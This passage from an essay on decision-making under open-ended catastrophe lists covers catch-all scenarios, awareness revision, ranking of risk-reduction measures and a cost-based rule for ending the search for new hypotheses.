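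They apply this to solar radiation management. A policy-maker might prefer it in every listed scenario and still reject it because of the extra column. Suppose the listed scenarios give it an average advantage of 10 units over doing nothing, and the policy-maker thinks there is a 5% chance that something unlisted will happen. Rejecting it makes sense only if it would then do worse than doing nothing by more than

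(0.95 × 10) / 0.05 = 190 units

A critic can ask why the surprises should be that much worse with spraying than without it, since unchecked warming would also push the climate into conditions nobody has experienced. People can then argue about the catch-all, but only by introducing a probability that is even harder to support than the others.

Policy-makers who expect surprises can sometimes allow for them in advance. Suppose an official gives severe harm a 2% chance, but thinks new discoveries are equally likely to raise this estimate to 10% or leave it unchanged. By a principle that Steele and Stefánsson defend, the official should already give it a 6% chance, the average of the two possible estimates. The official can apply this principle without knowing what the discoveries will be, but only if they can say what the later estimates might be.

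Real surprises can also change how the existing entries compare. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) explains that standard Bayesian theory has no rule for a completely new possibility, because it treats all learning as an update of earlier beliefs. One proposal, Reverse Bayesianism, preserves the ratios between the old probabilities. Suppose investigators think contaminated water is twice as likely as contaminated food to have caused an outbreak. When they discover a new virus and give it a 40% chance, water falls to 40% and food to 20%. But if they instead discover a toxin that dissolves only in water, the ratio of water to food should change. Steele and Stefánsson reject the proposal as a general rule because of counterexamples like this.

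Carpenter and colleagues raised the problem for AI in December 2025, writing that nobody could fully list the harmful events to which probabilities might apply. Their answer was to keep adding scenarios for underwriters to price. Steele and Stefánsson see a similar purpose in scenario planning. Planners try to cover the possibilities broadly enough that later discoveries only fill in details and don't change the choice of measure. They can fail at this, and they cannot confirm beforehand that they have succeeded.

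### Choosing measures and ending the search

An agency can choose from only a limited number of measures, however many catastrophes it can imagine. If the options are a vaccine factory, a sewage-testing network and better laboratory security, there are only six ways to rank them by usefulness against a given catastrophe, or 13 if ties are allowed. The same measure may be best against thousands of invented pandemics, and the agency doesn't have to tell those pandemics apart.

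Comparing measures by the expected deaths they prevent can also avoid an infinite total. Suppose one measure prevents half the deaths in the first 10 hypotheses of the sum above, another prevents half the deaths in the first 8, and neither affects the rest. Both leave an infinite expected loss, but the first measure prevents about 85 expected deaths and the second about 37. The untouched hypotheses don't affect the comparison. This method still requires probabilities for the hypotheses that the measures affect, and a reason to think the measures don't affect the others.

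Grouping hypotheses by the measures they favour needs no probabilities, but choosing between the groups needs either probabilities or a rule such as minimax regret. Such rules remain exposed to an unlimited list, since one new scenario was enough to overturn the choice in the earlier loss table. The agency therefore also needs a way to decide when to stop looking. It can examine another hypothesis as long as

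s × g > c

where s is the chance that the examination will change a decision, g is the average gain when it does, and c is the cost. Suppose an examination costs $20,000, and 4 of the last 200 changed a decision, with an average gain of $3 million. The expected gain is $60,000, so the search is worth continuing. If only 1 in 200 had done so, the expected gain would be $15,000 and the agency should stop.

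This rule also uses a probability, but an agency can estimate it from its own records of how often examining another hypothesis has been useful, without estimating how likely any catastrophe is. However, a few discoveries may account for most of the benefit. A warning like the one about mirror bacteria might turn up once in several thousand examinations and be worth more than all the other findings together, and a record of 200 examinations would probably not include one. An agency should therefore reserve some time for open-ended searching even when recent results have been poor, and should reopen the list whenever somebody presents evidence of a new mechanism.

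### A partial ranking

The objection is right that nobody can rank every possible catastrophe. The list is endless, the share each catastrophe gets under equal weighting depends on how people divide the list, and a new discovery can change the order of old entries. So nobody can honestly claim that the danger at the top of a list is the worst that exists.

An agency can still rank some catastrophe hypotheses even if critics can invent endless new ones. Mirror bacteria deserve more attention than polywater because evidence supports several steps in their pathway, and inventing another thousand chemicals like polywater doesn't weaken that evidence. The agency can make this comparison without ranking mirror bacteria against solar radiation management. If a critic proposes a new catastrophe, the agency can ask for its mechanism, check whether a rival possibility cancels it, and find out whether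 it would change which measure to fund. Most invented catastrophes will fail at least one of these tests, and any that passes them all belongs on the list.
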